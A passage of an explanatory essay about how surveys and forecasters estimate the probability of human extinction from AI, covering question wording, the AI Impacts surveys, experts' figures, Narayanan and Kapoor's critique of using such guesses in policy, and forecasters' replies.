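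The follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Another reader of the announcement suggested separating their effects with a survey that also gave odds for common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the answers stayed tiny, the format would be responsible, and if they went back up, the lightning example would be.

Nobody knows how much the experts' answers would change. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had considered views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The critic he was answering agreed, but said the effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

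Polls that ask for percentages also give different results. An earlier poll of Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found a median estimate of about 15% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but the most common answer was about 1%, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either figure.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This definition is much broader than the tournament's. A future in which billions of people live comfortably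 but AI systems make every important decision forever could count here but wouldn't count as extinction in the tournament.

The median in 2023 was 5%. AI Impacts' fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (Kestin and Soares, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%, so the doubled median may overstate how much more worried researchers became.

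Round numbers probably explain much of the difference. If 49 out of 100 people answer 10% or more and the other 51 answer 5% or less, mostly exactly 5%, the median is 5%. If two people then switch from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so the median only just reached 10%. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% did, depending on the question.

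The survey also had a low response rate. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, the median will be too high. If only a quarter of the people who didn't reply would have said 10% or more, the share among everyone emailed would be about 28%, not the 51% the survey found. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. It's unclear which way that pushes the result.

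Wording changes the dates as well. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there's an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But they gave 2098 when asked about the year it would be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two answers should be nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart. In the 2023 round the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). If researchers can't give consistent dates for a development they work on, their percentages for what happens afterwards deserve even less weight.

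These figures can also seem to be confirmed by sources that repeat them. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models learn from text that includes reports about the surveys, so their 10% probably repeats the experts' estimates and is not a second opinion.

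Narayanan and Kapoor say that policymakers should ignore surveys like this. That seems right for the number itself, which doesn't belong in a cost-benefit calculation. But the survey is still useful evidence that many researchers outside the companies and campaign groups take the possibility seriously.

### What the figures are about

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Several well-known people then gave their own estimates. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects others, including estimates from Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving, formerly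 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

The table also includes two group results. One is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The other is from a Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed after a talk about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky.

| Who | Event | By when | Condition | Probability |
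|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None given | 10% |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | None given | Over 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | No date | None given | About 50% |
| Williams (reportedly) | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| 272 experts | Over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, for example | 2025–2030 | Business as usual | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks |
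| 89 people at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | No date | Nobody impedes AI development | 70% |

These numbers measure different things. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in losses, so someone could think a loss of that size is very likely and still think extinction is nearly impossible. Williams gave his 70% on the assumption that governments and companies do nothing, and he might give a much lower figure without that assumption. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk by someone who thinks the danger is nearly certain, and they answered just after hearing him.

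Hubinger's "over 10%" and the tournament experts' 3% are further apart than they look, because Hubinger's estimate covers a much shorter period. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would be at least 1% a year, more than 25 times the experts' figure of about 0.04%. But the risk may not be constant. Someone who expects one dangerous period, when AI first overtakes people, could put nearly all of the risk into a few years.

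News reports also drop the qualifications. In a BBC interview, Hinton said both that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Within days, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* left out these caveats and reported that he "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". The article also reduced the study of 272 experts to a single 10% chance of catastrophic harm, although the experts had rated 24 risks separately and given more than 10% to 18 of them.

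Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, whose rough guess of 10% appeared in Aird's spreadsheet, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The phrase avoids false precision, but it's as open to interpretation as Kent's "serious possibility". One reader may take it to mean 2% and another 40%, and they would want very different laws.

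### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these estimates, but not to people making them or companies using them for their own decisions. They argue that a government needs to be able to explain its reasons to the people whose actions it restricts, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download. The companies and researchers who benefit from open models would suffer a definite loss because of a guessed risk.

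Some critics say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting past cases, but must choose which cases to count, called the reference class. For car accidents, the choice might change the estimate by about 20%, a small enough difference for an insurer. The choice is much harder for political events. Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

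An example from titotal suggests that even a large reference class may not make an estimate of extinction risk reliable. Researchers recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending the trend line from the worst recorded attack to the whole human race gives a chance of about 3 in a billion that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the line has to extend across another seven. If it bends down very slightly, the estimate is at least 1,000 times lower. titotal advises readers not to take the 3 in a billion figure very seriously.

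The second way is to work the probability out from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives exact odds of catching a suspect because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Real cases are rarely like this, but asteroids come close. Astronomers can work out how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen. Physics, with some data from nuclear tests, shows how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. There's no comparable theory of AI. Some people estimate how much computing power an AI would need by guessing how much the human brain uses, but those estimates don't show whether anyone could control the result.

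That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters can ask you to trust their record instead of their reasons, but the thought experiment with F and G was meant to rule that out. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that tournament participants had written. One suggestion was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the participants' numbers better than anyone else's.

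Even with a better model, you would still have to guess how likely it is to be wrong, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect guesses about the probability of AI causing human extinction to be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. In some circles, a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they don't discuss these reasons, because the people who want restrictions are citing high figures and so have to defend them.

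Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can use forecasts of smaller steps in AI, such as test scores or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build up a track record on those. But a question has to be precise for anyone to grade the answer, and making it precise can leave out what people care about. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but weren't alarmed by it, because the question only asked about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

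They largely agree with Alexander that assigning probabilities to unique events isn't wrong in principle. But they think these particular estimates are unreliable, and though they accept that this could change, they don't expect it to.

### Replies from forecasters

Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future, and that Narayanan and Kapoor make theirs in words rather than numbers. They call for policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". They also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much.

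She also argues that numbers are useful for tracking how opinion changes. In December 2021, the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34%. It rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. In the same weeks, newspaper headlines said that Russia probably wouldn't invade, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It would have been hard to tell from the words alone whether an invasion was becoming more likely.

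The invasion is a good example of what forecasts can do, but forecasters could watch troops arriving at a border and found out within weeks whether they were right. Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI. Hickman cites the researcher James Acton, who compares predicting nuclear escalation to predicting a modern American election using only the results from before 1804. He still thinks it's worth trying, because it makes you ask which events would raise or lower the odds.

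Hickman illustrates this with two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person gives such an attack a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

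The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If there's a 1% chance of an attack that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand, that alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk they claim to believe in. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can't consistently go above one in 10,000 after it happens. The mistake in Hickman's example also supports her case, because nobody would have noticed it if the first person had said "negligible" and then "worrying".

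### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader supported policies that help even if the risk is tiny, but wanted to know whether they would be enough if it was large.

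Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore everything will be fine. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue this, because they think governments should act on AI in other ways. But a minister who reads their essay and leaves extinction out of a cost-benefit calculation has treated its probability as zero, which nobody has given a reason to do.

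The opposite mistake, which resembles Karnofsky's modesty probabilities, is to give too high a figure for fear of seeming overconfident. titotal imagines asking a friend named Ed for the chance of a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. Knowing little about AI likewise justifies neither a 5% figure nor zero.

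Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict other people's freedom. This is persuasive when someone wants to publish software that seems harmless, but less so when a company wants to build a chemical plant next to a town. Most people would expect the company to show that the plant is safe, even though the neighbours can't prove that it will explode. The disagreement is therefore partly about which of these cases AI development resembles, and a better estimate of the risk wouldn't completely settle it.

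Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if the estimates were good. To use a probability to choose a policy, you need to know what it would be without the policy. This is easy for asteroids, because you can work out how often they'd hit the Earth if nobody did anything. If you included the chance that people would deflect them, you might get a figure near zero and wrongly conclude that nobody needed to prepare. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it do what they want as a normal part of making a product, so there's no natural "do nothing" case to start from.

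Something similar happened in the institute's follow-up project, during which six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed this to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. If a government then relaxed because the estimates had fallen, it would remove the reason for the fall. Williams avoids this problem by stating his assumptions. You can't tell from Irving's 50% whether he expects any laws to pass.

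### Using a guess in a rule or a decision

A law could use these figures to set a numerical threshold, such as a ban on any AI project with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The tournament shows why this would be difficult. If the 1% limit applied to all AI development until 2100, development would be legal by the superforecasters' median estimate and illegal by the experts'. By the college graduates' estimates, it would be illegal if they were asked for percentages and legal if they were asked for odds. Nobody could measure whether a project met the limit, so a company could pass by choosing its assessors carefully, and a regulator could make it fail in the same way.

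A rule can also leave out probabilities. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio, the heads of several AI companies and many others signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the statement but praise it for being blunt. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign it, but it doesn't help them decide how much to give up to reduce that risk.

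You can work backwards from the decision, as one of Alexander's commenters did with the computer warranty. Suppose a policy would slow AI down, and a million people would die because medical research slowed as a result (an invented figure). The table shows how many lives the policy would be expected to save if it removed a tenth, or a hundredth, of the risk of extinction from AI, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

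| Estimate of extinction from AI | Saved if the policy removes a tenth | Saved if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 3% | 24 million | 2.4 million |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 3 million | 300,000 |
| Graduates asked for a percentage, 2% | 16 million | 1.6 million |
| Graduates asked for odds, 1 in 30 million | 27 | 3 |

If the policy removes a tenth of the risk, it's worth its cost on both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates, so their eightfold disagreement doesn't affect the choice. If it removes only a hundredth, the experts should support it and the superforecasters should oppose it. The choice then depends as much on how well the policy works as on how large the risk is, though people discuss the policy's effectiveness far less than p(doom).

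Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this table shows the danger of such calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a guess of 1% seems to justify stopping AI development, and they compare the version that counts future generations too to Pascal's wager. The last row answers them better than any argument about principle, because it shows that the calculation can also come out the other way. But it also supports their main point, since a government that used the graduates' figures could justify almost anything by choosing how to ask the question.

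Participants in the tournament agreed more about what to do than about the size of the risk. The organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 extra researchers among different threats to humanity. The experts and the superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI.
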